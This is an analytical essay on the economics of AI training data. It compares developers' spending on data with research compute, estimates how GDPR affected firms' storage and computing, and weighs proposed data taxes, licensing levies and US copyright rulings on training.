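The breakdown doesn't list data separately. At MiniMax and Z.ai, payments to data vendors would most likely come under other costs, which also include marketing and rent. Even if all the other costs were for data, MiniMax would have spent only 61% as much on data as on research compute, and Z.ai only 26%.

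Anthropic could have spent at most $5.3 billion on data in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion for the year, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The earlier estimate of $2.9 billion for staff and other costs came from a forecast near the end of the year, and actual spending was higher. The $5.3 billion probably includes the $1.5 billion settlement with book authors, because companies normally record a settlement when they agree to it. Without the settlement, $3.8 billion would remain for data, salaries, marketing and all other costs.

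Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show more directly that research compute costs more than data. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so costs were about $17 billion. Compute accounted for $8.95 billion, and Tom's Hardware's figures imply about another $3.1 billion for marketing and fees to sales partners. That leaves roughly $5 billion for data, staff and everything else, compared with at least $5.9 billion for training, research and other internal computing.

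Staff pay must have made up a good part of the $5 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives a headcount of about 5,300 in September. At an illustrative $500,000 each a year, that many people would cost $1.3 billion over six months. Anthropic therefore spent less on data than on research compute, and probably far less. The $1 billion it had discussed for environments would be about 8% of its yearly spending on research compute.

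Data is also a small expense for the industry as a whole. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Anthropic's quarterly figure is annualized, the two companies together spend about $90 billion a year on compute. Depue's $7 billion would be 8% of that even if they were the data vendors' only customers.

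### Did human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They divided the combined revenue of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, by the compute cost of the final training runs for leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

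A final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Before starting one, the developer runs experiments, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. In March 2026 Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of research compute went on final runs. They worked out the cost of each run from its FLOP, the price of renting chips and an assumed range for how efficiently developers use them, then compared the total with reported spending. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. (MiniMax's figure is high partly because of a large video model.)

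If these shares applied to all the developers in Zhu and Kang's comparison, the developers spent 30% to 70% as much on labelling as on research compute. Even that range is probably too high, because Zhu and Kang counted all the labelling companies' revenue but only some of the models that the developers released. The revenue figures are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang cite a Bloomberg report that Scale's revenue was about $870 million in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel say it was more than $1.4 billion.

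Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, mostly because Mercor's annual revenue rate rose from $1 million to $100 million. The 88-fold figure can't measure growth in total spending, because Mercor's increase added only $99 million to a total that includes Scale's $870 million.

Zhu and Kang's two case studies use a price for data that they assumed. MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using $500,000 of compute. At the assumed $100 per example, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. Zhu and Kang note that MiniMax could have got examples from another model instead of paying people. Even $14 million would be about a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

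Zhu and Kang say they mean the marginal cost of the final run, and by that definition they may well be right. Their comparison is useful for a developer that already knows which methods work. Such a developer can skip most of the experiments that a frontier developer has to pay for, so expert data could be its largest expense if it had to buy all of that data new.

### Why Depue expects data to be the limit

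Data can matter more than its price suggests, and Depue thinks a lack of it is now the main obstacle to automating most office work. He argues that existing methods can learn almost any such job from enough examples, and that models do badly mainly where the knowledge is private or unwritten. He thinks frontier models would be about as good at accounting, law and medicine as they are at programming if they had as much data for those jobs. Better data efficiency wouldn't solve this, because even a perfect learner can't learn a procedure that nobody has recorded.

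The last point seems right, but the comparison with programming is weaker evidence than Depue suggests. Programming has an unusual amount of public data, and software can check the answers, which it can't do for most legal advice. An accountant's sums are easier to check, so accounting would be a fairer test of Depue's claim.

Depue also predicts that developers will spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030, arguing that data is as important as compute. That doesn't follow, because spending on an input depends on its price as well as its importance, and developers may find a cheaper substitute. At $2,000 a task, $100 billion would buy 50 million tasks a year. That is 50,000 for each of 1,000 occupations, twice as many as DeepSeek used for programming in V3.2. Spending could still reach $100 billion if tasks become much longer and harder, as Barber and Denain's interviewees expect.

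Spending on data would almost double every year if it rose from $7 billion to $100 billion in four years. That is slower than the recent growth in compute spending, which Epoch AI estimates at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If compute spending kept growing even threefold a year, data spending could reach $100 billion and still be a smaller share of the budget than it is now.

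### Poor learners and fast followers

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that more and better data, along with the compute to produce it, has driven most of the recent progress. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion, about 165,000 times as many. Even after pretraining, developers still need hundreds of experts to teach a model each new skill, whereas a person who can already program doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

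This is good evidence that models learn inefficiently, but it doesn't explain why they have improved. Models could need enormous amounts of data at every stage even if most of the year-to-year improvement came from larger models, more practice or better training methods.

Patel also points to how quickly competitors catch up. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. In his view, competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but can't copy its architecture or training tricks this way. If the tricks were responsible for most progress, he argues, open models should be further behind.

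Competitors do collect Claude's answers. Denain and Wu note that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax took more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers probably include other developers training on Claude's answers, but Mint doesn't report how many.

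But a model's answers reflect everything that went into making it. If a developer found a better training method and used no new data, its model would still give better answers, and competitors could still train on them. The short lag therefore suggests that copying works well, but not that data improved the leading model.

Denain and Wu point out that competitors can also catch up by reading published research, hearing rumours or simply learning that something is possible. Competitors might therefore spend less on experiments and a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge also sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to environments contributed greatly to two of those companies' models. That would be evidence that data matters,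 but it would also mean that competitors caught up partly by buying the same products as the leaders.

Depue and Dwarkesh Patel also disagree about competition. Depue expects privately collected data to give each developer a lasting advantage and make models less alike, while Patel says competitors can copy the benefit within months. If Patel is right, developers have less reason to pay for expert data, and a law that made it more expensive would put the companies that buy it at a disadvantage to those that copy.

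### What a spending cap would do

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is much more sceptical about expert data. He thinks AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having people make or label individual examples. His figure is a judgement, as are Depue's forecast and Patel's account of what drives progress, and none of the three has measured how much progress would slow without the data.

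Greenblatt's main reason is that companies spend much more on researchers and on compute for experiments. Their accounts support him on compute, but the effect of a cap depends on how well other inputs can replace the missing data. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on expert data and $12 billion on research compute, roughly Anthropic's planned spending on environments and its 2026 rate for compute. Suppose too that it has divided the money sensibly, and that progress is proportional to a combination of the two. Then a cap of $100 million would have these effects:

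| Elasticity of substitution between expert data and compute | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 0.76 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 41% |

The middle value is the one Hao and Merrill derived for model size and training text. Nobody knows whether it applies to expert data, but Greenblatt's figure is right only if the elasticity is at least about that high. A fixed cap would also do more damage over time, because a company would probably want to spend more and more on data.

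Greenblatt thinks there are good substitutes for expert-made data because models can increasingly write their own tasks and grade the results, and because much labelling requires decent judgement more than rare expertise. The automated methods for making programming tasks support his view. But Kourabi and Patel report that people still write most rubrics, though some companies are trying to have models write them.

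He also expects skills to carry over between subjects, so that a developer doesn't need to buy data for each one. The evidence is mixed. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, practice in mathematics carried over well to code but only partly to open-ended questions. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer well to other abilities.

Greenblatt and Depue interpret Anthropic's progress in cybersecurity differently. Depue credits Anthropic's lead to focused collection of data and tasks. Greenblatt says its models keep getting better at cybersecurity even though the company doesn't seem to be hiring many experts in the field to label data. Both could be right if Anthropic's own researchers made most of the tasks with help from its models, because Depue would call that data collection and Greenblatt would count most of it as research.

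### Is better data the real algorithmic progress?

The same problem of definition affects the broader claim that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, and they usually credit better algorithms. But some of the improvement comes from choosing better text, as when researchers filter web pages more carefully. Researchers studying algorithms may count this filtering as a better method, although it changes only the data.

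For language models up to 2023, the available estimates seem to contradict the claim. Ho and colleagues found that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 had cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930 with specific changes that had nothing to do with data, such as new model designs. The remaining factor is

22,000 / 6,930 = 3.2

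Even if all of this came from better data, it would be only about an eighth of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

But one of Gundlach's co-authors has warned against crediting the remainder to data, because other improvements could also explain it. Both estimates also measure only loss on ordinary text, so they leave out most of what post-training does for a model. They end in 2023, before developers began buying environments in large numbers. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI later built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. They credit the gains to post-training and to more compute for reinforcement learning. More compute helps only if the model has suitable tasks to practise on, so it is difficult to divide the credit between compute and the tasks.

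### What would separate the views

A developer could test much of this by training two copies of a model with the same compute and methods, but omitting expert data for one profession, such as tax accounting, from the second copy's training. It could spend the money saved on giving that copy more practice in other subjects. If the second copy did almost as well on unfamiliar accounting problems, Greenblatt would be right that other inputs can replace expert data. If it did far worse and extra compute didn't help, Depue's view would look much stronger, at least for that profession. To test Patel's claim about progress over time, the developer could train a current model without any expert data acquired in the past two years.

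Outsiders could compare how fast models improve in professions where vendors recruit heavily and in those where they don't. This comparison could mislead, because developers tend to buy data where they already expect it to work. A better test would be a case where the supply of data stopped for a reason unrelated to its expected usefulness. Something like this happened in 2025, when Meta absorbed most of Scale AI and several other developers largely stopped buying from it. Models kept improving at about the same rate, but Surge, Mercor and others took over much of the work, so those developers still had access to expert data.

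## What happened to firms when privacy law made data more expensive

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the cost of data for more than 20 million firms at once, whether or not the data was useful to them. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including customers and employees. Firms have to protect this information, record how they use it, report breaches, and correct or delete a person's records on request. Breaking the rules can cost a firm €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Few of these firms were training AI models, but their response is rare evidence of what buyers of data and computing do when data becomes more expensive.

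### Storage and computing after 2018

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied the billing records of a large cloud provider, a company that rents out storage and computing over the internet. Their February 2026 revision covers about 37,000 firms. The records show how many gigabytes each firm stored every month and how many core-hours of computing it used. (A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour.)

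The study compared firms that used only European data centres before the law with firms that used only American ones, matching them by industry and by how much cloud service they bought. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had for the two years before the law took effect, the firms using American data centres show what would probably have happened to the others without it.

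In the first year under the law, European firms stored about 13% less data than the comparison with American firms implied, and in the second year 26% less. Their computing was 8% lower in the first year and 15% lower in the second. These figures are differences in logarithms, and the exact second-year percentages are 23% for data and 14% for computing. European firms may still have been adding data, but more slowly than American firms.

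After one year, the gap was half as large as it was at the end of the main sample in March 2020. When Demirer and colleagues added three more quarters of data, the gap began to level off. That looks more like a one-time drop than a permanently lower growth rate, although the pandemic and a new privacy law in California make the later months hard to interpret.

Firms moving their data to another provider or to their own machines probably doesn't explain the results, because Demirer and colleagues found similar ones for firms that used only this provider and for startups, which seldom own servers. Firms also did more than delete files they never used, since that alone would have left their computing unchanged.

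### From the cost of data to the cost of production

To estimate what the law cost, Demirer and colleagues assume that a firm combines computing, C, and stored data, D, to produce information, I, which it then uses to make whatever it sells:

I = (ωC^ρ + D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ω measures how much the firm gets out of its computing, and ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A firm that produces its information as cheaply as possible will choose

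C/D = (ω × price of data / price of computing)^σ

In the model, the law multiplies the price of data by 1 + λ, where λ is the wedge between the provider's storage price and the firm's full cost of data, including security, deletion requests and the risk of fines. The higher the wedge, the more computing the firm uses for each gigabyte.

Estimating the elasticity σ requires price changes unrelated to a firm's own needs. Cloud prices vary between data centres, and firms rarely move their data because doing so is slow and expensive. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at where each firm had kept its data ten months earlier and how list prices at those sites had changed since. They estimated σ at between 0.32 and 0.44, which means data and computing are strong complements.

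They then estimated λ from the change in C/D after the law. They adjusted for changes in prices, each firm's earlier mix of inputs, and the trend among American firms in the same industry, then attributed the remaining change to the law. If European firms changed their technology for some other reason, the estimated cost of the law would include the effect of that change. The average wedge was 22.4%.

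| Industry | Elasticity | Rise in cost of data | Rise in cost of information | Information's share of costs | Rise in production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.44 | 28.1% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 0.62% |
| Services | 0.41 | 20.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 0.32 | 15.3% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.08% |

Production costs rose so little because information is a small share of firms' costs, and only 23% of what they spend on it goes to data. The rest goes to computing. The average cost of information rose by 3.9%. Switching from data to computing saved firms only 0.3 percentage points, so substitution did almost nothing to keep the increase small. For a software firm, information is about 12% of all costs, so a 5.3% rise in the cost of information raises production costs by roughly 0.6%.

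The added cost across the three industries is about €18.1 billion a year. This figure excludes the benefits of privacy, any loss of innovation, and fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer.

The cost estimates have risen since earlier versions of the paper. In December 2024, Demirer and colleagues estimated that the cost of data had risen by 20% and production costs by 0.1% to 0.5%, with a total cost of about €16 billion. They also estimated that data made up 19% of information spending. The estimated falls in storage and computing have hardly changed.

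The 22% figure is less certain than those falls. Among firms that used both services, data per unit of computing fell by about 13%, which implies a wedge of about 39% if the elasticity is 0.4. But when Demirer and colleagues dropped the matching by industry and size, the fall was only 3.5%, which implies a wedge of about 9%. Their preferred estimate is a reasonable middle value, but a modest change in method could change it substantially.

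### Why computing fell too

When data becomes more expensive, a firm that still wants the same amount of information will use less data and slightly more computing. But information also costs more, so the firm will want less of it and cut back on both inputs. With an elasticity of 0.4 and a 3.9% rise in the cost of information, the switch from data to computing adds only about 1.5% to computing, so a fairly small cut in information is enough to outweigh it. If computing had been a good substitute for data, firms might have bought more computing instead.

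Complementarity explains why computing fell, but not why it fell by as much as 15%. A drop that large implies that firms cut their use of information by about 16% when costs rose 3.9%, or by more than 4% for each 1% increase. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's other assumption, taken from a study of French firms, that information and other inputs are also complements.

Some firms may have abandoned whole projects because of the legal risk. The law may also have made computing more expensive. Demirer and colleagues note that their method measures only the extra cost of data relative to computing, so their estimate would then be too low. Given both possibilities, I would treat the rise of 0.1% to 0.6% as a cautious estimate.

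The elasticity for ordinary firms is about half the 0.76 that Hao and Merrill derived from the Chinchilla formula, so these firms change their mix of inputs about half as much when prices change. The two numbers measure different things, because the first reflects how firms adjust their purchases within a few years, while the formula describes a developer that is free to design a new model around the new prices.

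In the earlier example of a company limited to $100 million a year of expert data, progress would slow by about 55% if the lower elasticity of 0.4 applied, compared with 22% at an elasticity of 0.76. But there's no particular reason to think that expert-written tasks have the same elasticity as customer records.

### Rules that brought data centres home

Rules about sending personal data abroad seem to have brought more computing into the countries that adopted them, at least in larger economies, even though a law that makes data harder to use could lead firms to do their computing elsewhere. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, compared data centre openings in 195 countries between 2010 and 2024. They had a language model rate the strictness of each country's law, checked a large sample by hand, and looked at what happened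 after a country first adopted rules at least as strict as the GDPR's.

Across all countries, the estimated increase was 0.8 data centre openings a year, but the standard error was 1.2, so the true effect could easily be zero. The increase was clearer in countries with above-median GDP, at about 1.2 openings a year, or 40% more than before. There was no increase in poorer countries. There was also no effect on cryptocurrency data centres, which don't handle personal data, so it is less likely that a general building boom explains the result.

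The number of data centres in a country can rise even as firms do less computing overall. Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain this with a model in which the law forces firms to do a minimum share of their computing at home, where it costs more. Suppose computing costs $1 a unit abroad and $1.20 at home, and a 1% rise in the average price cuts total use by 2%. If the law raises the domestic share from 20% to 50%, the average price rises from $1.04 to $1.10 and total computing falls by about 11%. Domestic computing still more than doubles, because its share grows by much more than the total shrinks.

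In this model, the rule changes where data centres are built and also raises costs, because local firms pay more for computing and countries duplicate one another's facilities. However, Kässi and Lehdonvirta counted sites, and a new site may be tiny. They also point out that frontier training needs specialised chips available in only some places, so a country could gain data centres for ordinary business while its firms still relied on foreign ones for frontier AI.

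A transfer rule can attract data centres because it rewards firms for processing data inside the country. A charge on training there should not be expected to do the same, because it would reward firms for leaving.

### Small firms and new products

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. Large firms probably found it easier to pay for lawyers and engineers. Regulators also pursued small businesses, and a quarter of the 1,730 published fines were for less than €2,000.

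Other studies, which Demirer and colleagues review, suggest that the law weakened competition. Peukert and colleagues (2022) and Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that the market for online advertising services became more concentrated. New firms seem to have suffered too. Jia and colleagues (2021) found that investment in technology ventures fell, and Janßen and colleagues (2021) found that apps left the market and developers created fewer new ones. Estimates of production costs don't capture any of this, because a firm that never started has no costs to measure. Some of the apps that disappeared may have had hardly any users, though, so fewer apps doesn't necessarily mean less innovation.

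These losses may also have had little to do with data as an input to making products. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) finds that changes in website visits fit best with sites having more trouble using data to attract visitors and people becoming more aware of their privacy. An AI developer doesn't use web text to find customers, so this kind of harm wouldn't carry over to pretraining.

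### How far this applies to frontier training

A 22% increase in the price of data would hardly affect a frontier developer at present. The company in the earlier example spends $1 billion a year on data and $12 billion on research compute. The table shows what it would have to pay for the same results if data became more expensive, using an elasticity of 0.4. The delay is based on compute continuing to grow fivefold a year.

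| Price of data | Data's share of spending | Total cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8% | Unchanged | None |
| 22% higher | 9% | 2% higher | 4 days |
| 10 times higher | 25% | 41% higher | 11 weeks |
| 100 times higher | 57% | 3.6 times higher | 9 months |

Data's small share of costs protected firms from the GDPR, but that share grows as the price of data rises. A small share would therefore protect an AI developer from a modest price increase but not from a very large one.

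Increases of that size are quite possible for public text. The GDPR added a percentage to a cost that firms already paid, whereas developers have been getting most of their web text for almost nothing. Even a price of a few dollars per million tokens would be a very large percentage increase. For this kind of text, comparing a levy with the cost of compute is more useful than the GDPR estimate.

Web text should also be easier to replace than the personal records in the cloud study. A developer that loses one website can often find the same facts on another, as the experiments with opt-outs showed, but a shop can't learn what its own customers want from another shop's customer list. Specialised company records, which developers increasingly want for training on office work, may be closer to the customer list in this respect.

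The firms in the study also had fewer ways to respond than the leading AI laboratories do. Demirer and colleagues excluded multinationals, partly because those firms could move data, computing or whole operations across borders. The largest AI developers can do this too, and they can spread the fixed costs of compliance over far more revenue than a typical cloud customer has.

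## Laws and taxes that would put a price on training data

The GDPR made data more expensive as a side effect of protecting privacy. In 2023 Joshua Sammet, William Wale and a co-author proposed a tax designed to raise the cost of data. They wanted to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, without slowing specialised systems such as those that read medical images. No government has adopted their tax. Developers are more likely to have to pay for data under copyright law, and most people who support such payments want writers to be compensated rather than AI development to be delayed.

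### A tax on parameters times data

A flat fee per byte would fall on plenty of harmless research, such as counting the most common words on the web. Sammet and Wale therefore multiplied the amount of data by the size of the model. Their fee for a trained model is

max(γ × P × D − cap, 0)

P is the number of parameters that training adjusts, D is the size of the dataset in bytes, and γ is a tax rate that can differ between text, images and other data. The cap exempts small models. A developer that continues training an existing model pays the fee for the new version minus the fee for the old one, so splitting training into many small steps does not lower the total fee.

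To set the rate for text, they decided that OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, should owe $1 billion. They took its dataset to be 45 terabytes and left out the cap, which gives

γ = $1 billion / (175 billion × 45 trillion) = $1.27 × 10^−16

per parameter per byte. At this rate, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents.

This is in effect a tax on compute. Assuming six FLOP per parameter per token and four bytes per token, parameters times bytes equals two thirds of the FLOP used in a single pass over the data, so the rate is about $85 per 10^18 FLOP. If 10^18 FLOP costs a dollar, the tax is 85 times the compute bill for a model of any size trained in one pass. The tax rises by the same amount for 1% more parameters as for 1% more text, whereas a tax on tokens alone would encourage developers to train larger models on less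 text.

The figure of 45 terabytes is wrong, though. The paper that introduced GPT-3 gives that as the size of the Common Crawl download before filtering. OpenAI kept 570 gigabytes and added smaller collections of books and other text. At the proposed rate, the tax on those 570 gigabytes would be only $12.7 million. Collecting $1 billion would take a rate 79 times as high, and the tax on the skin-cancer detector would then be $58, which is still trivial.

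Compute for a model with a trillion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, or 120 terabytes, would cost $180 million at the same price. The tax would be $15 billion at the original rate and $1.2 trillion at the corrected one. The delay formula from the scaling-law calculations, ln k / ln g, gives the time developers would need to afford the same run. The original rate makes the run 86 times as expensive, which delays it by 2.8 years with compute growing fivefold a year. The corrected rate delays it by 5.5 years.

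These delays assume that budgets keep growing as before, that every developer pays, and that the tax falls in line with the price of compute. A tax fixed in dollars would cause longer delays over time, because cheaper chips would reduce only the small part of the cost that isn't tax. If chips deliver 1.37 times as many FLOP per dollar each year and budgets supply the rest of the growth, the delay at the original rate is 3.4 years and keeps lengthening. Counting a threefold gain from better algorithms each year shortens the 2.8-year delay to 1.6 years.

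The wording of the law could also greatly change the bill. The formula taxes the size of the dataset, so repeating text adds no tax. A developer could make four passes through 7.5 trillion tokens instead of one pass through 30 trillion, lose very little quality, and cut the delay from 2.8 years to 1.9. Sammet and Wale would enforce the tax with logs of how much data passes through the chips, but those logs would count the repeats, which the formula doesn't tax. For a mixture-of-experts model, the bill also depends on which parameters count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose training run used only about $10 million of compute, would owe $27 billion if P counts all 1.6 trillion parameters, but about $820 million if it counts only the 49 billion active for each token.

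### Objections to the tax

Commenters on the proposal doubted that anyone could enforce it. One compared it to a global carbon tax, which has never won broad support, and pointed out that a developer could rent servers in a country that didn't charge the tax. Sammet and Wale would require operators to keep chip logs for at least a year, and would treat removing a chip's logging function as serious tax evasion or worse. They also suggested an international body modelled on the World Trade Organization or the organisation that monitors chemical weapons. Another commenter thought compute would be easier to police than carbon because it is concentrated in data centres. That would help a government enforce the tax, but it wouldn't stop other governments from choosing to host the industry instead. A developer facing $15 billion of tax on $180 million of compute would have a strong reason to move.

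The same critic suggested that a developer could train parts of a large model separately and combine them. Sammet and Wale doubted this, since a model probably has to be large during training to learn complicated functions. Kim and colleagues' ensembles suggest that it can work to some extent, at least when text is scarce. Splitting a model doesn't reduce a proportional tax, because a developer would owe the same total on five models a fifth of the size, trained on the same data, as on one. It saves money only because of the cap. If the cap waives the first $100 million of each model's fee, a developer would owe $900 million on a model with a $1 billion fee, but nothing on ten pieces with fees of $100 million each. To prevent this, the law would have to count models together if a developer meant to combine them.

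A more fundamental objection is that the danger from AI may come mostly from the first company to build a more capable model. Once that model exists, charging another company $1 billion to build a weaker one makes hardly any difference to safety. A carbon tax can charge all motorists at the same rate because a thousand of them do about a thousand times as much damage to the climate as one. The commenter who raised this objection suggested taxing only models with, say, at least 30% as many parameters as the leading one. He also argued that requiring permission from an international body would be simpler than a tax, since fewer than five companies are realistically competing, or perhaps twenty on a broad definition.

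Sammet and Wale accepted much of this and replied that they had been having similar thoughts. In their appendix, they partly defend the simple formula. A steeper one could spare small models and make the largest impossibly expensive, but only if lawmakers knew which size was dangerous. If they set the fee for a dangerous model at $1 trillion and someone then built an equally dangerous one with half the parameters, a proportional tax would still charge $500 billion, while an exponential one might charge almost nothing. A threshold of 30% would have the same weakness if a better training method let a much smaller model catch up.

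### What US courts have decided

Congress hasn't put a price on training data, but courts could by rejecting the fair-use defence. A developer would then need a licence for each protected work it copied, and the owner could refuse. Judges have so far disagreed about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm to the owner, a question that greatly affects whether owners can charge.

In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors sued over the books Meta had used to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, two days after the Bartz ruling, because the authors hadn't shown that AI writing would flood the market for their books. He rejected their claim for lost licence fees as circular, because an owner is owed a fee only if the law already requires a licence. But he warned that training "in many circumstances" would not be fair use, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic,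 music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. In a table of the rulings, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) lists the holding as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training took the opposite view of licence fees. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes, the short summaries its editors write of points of law. ROSS then paid a third party for about 25,000 training memos that used the headnotes to frame questions. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that the court counted harm both to Westlaw's existing business and to a potential market for licensing training data. The court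 also gave weight to ROSS's option of training on the court opinions themselves, which were free.

The ruling doesn't settle the matter for language models. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, the court distinguished ROSS's tool, which only found existing passages, from systems that write new text. A general chatbot also isn't an obvious replacement for any single source. But courts could still apply the reasoning about licences to language models, and every deal a developer signs with a publisher makes it easier for other publishers to argue that a market for licences exists. Developers that buy licences to reduce their legal risk may strengthen the case against those that don't.

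The largest test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including one from the New York Times. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide on fair use without a trial, and that in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The US Justice Department has argued in that litigation that training a language model can be fair use. In California, music publishers are making the flooding argument that failed in Kadrey. Their lawyer told a judge in October that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for song lyrics in six months, and Anthropic replied that demand for the publishers' own lyrics hadn't fallen. If the publishers' argument succeeds, the price of training will depend on a model's output as well as on the works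 copied to train it.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers in the New York litigation are suing over 10.8 million works. Damages would total $8.1 billion at the usual statutory minimum of $750 a work, or about $34 billion at the Bartz settlement's average of $3,109. If each work is an article of 1,000 tokens, a licence at the price OpenAI agreed with News Corp would cost only about $27 million a year. These totals are illustrations, because some of the works may not qualify for statutory damages.

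A payment for past copying would cause a one-time delay. Taking $8.1 billion from the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 would set the company back by about six weeks, and taking $34 billion would set it back by about eight months. Any continuing effect would depend on what the company had to pay afterwards and whether data owners would sell.

Owners may have another way to sue. In December 2026 the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Stein, revived claims by two media companies that OpenAI had trained on their articles. Weld (2026), in *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, reports that the court accepted their theory that removing copyright information from a work amounts to traditional infringement. US law sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each such violation and generally doesn't require owners to have registered the work. Such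 claims could put a price on much of the writing that the Bartz settlement left out.

### Opt-outs and licences elsewhere

European Union law lets a developer copy any work it can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved the right. For work published online, the owner must do this in machine-readable form. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. These rules don't set a price. A developer pays only if it wants a reserved work, and it negotiates the terms with the owner, which may be a one-time or annual fee. A model can still infringe copyright even if its training was lawful. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, holding that the mining exception didn't cover the memorised lyrics.

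UK copyright law is stricter than the EU's. Its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company training a commercial model in the UK generally has to negotiate permission to use protected work. In 2024 the government said it preferred an opt-out system like the EU's. After strong opposition from writers and musicians, it dropped that preference in March 2026 and left the existing law in place. Developers remain free to train their models in other countries.

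In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, with no right for owners to refuse. Companies would pay a share of the worldwide revenue from their models, at a rate set by a government-appointed body, and a central organisation would pass the money on to the owners. Developers would owe nothing until they began selling a model, but would then pay every year. The committee didn't propose a rate. At 1%, Anthropic would have owed about $163 million on its revenue for the first half of 2026. If the money had come entirely out of its compute budget, it would have lost about four days of compute. At 10%, it would have lost six or seven weeks.

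Levies on worldwide revenue could add up across countries, so a calculation for a single country can understate what developers would pay. If twenty countries each charged 1%, developers would pay 20% in total, unless governments agreed to divide one payment between them.

### Taxes on collective data

Licences pay the owners of particular works. Supporters of a data dividend think licensing misses much of what makes models valuable, such as Wikipedia, open-source code, forum posts and records of what people click on. Nobody can sensibly work out what each person contributed, so these supporters would tax companies that rely on this shared material and spend the money on public services or a common fund. An early version, from 2021, used a company's number of users as a rough measure of how much it depended on other people's data.

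A newer version of the tax starts from the model's abilities. Because every known way of building a capable model needs a lot of human data, the tax authority would presume that a fixed share of the profit came from the commons. If that share were 50% and a system earned $10 billion a year above its costs, $5 billion would be taxable. The taxable amount would fall to $2.5 billion if the company could show auditors that half of the model's abilities came from data it had licensed or otherwise properly acquired. The company would have to document where each dataset came from and how much it was used, and run experiments that removed the dataset to see what the model lost.

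A tax on profit would have collected nothing from Anthropic in the first half of 2026, whatever the rate, because the company made an operating loss. Taxing revenue instead would have raised a great deal.

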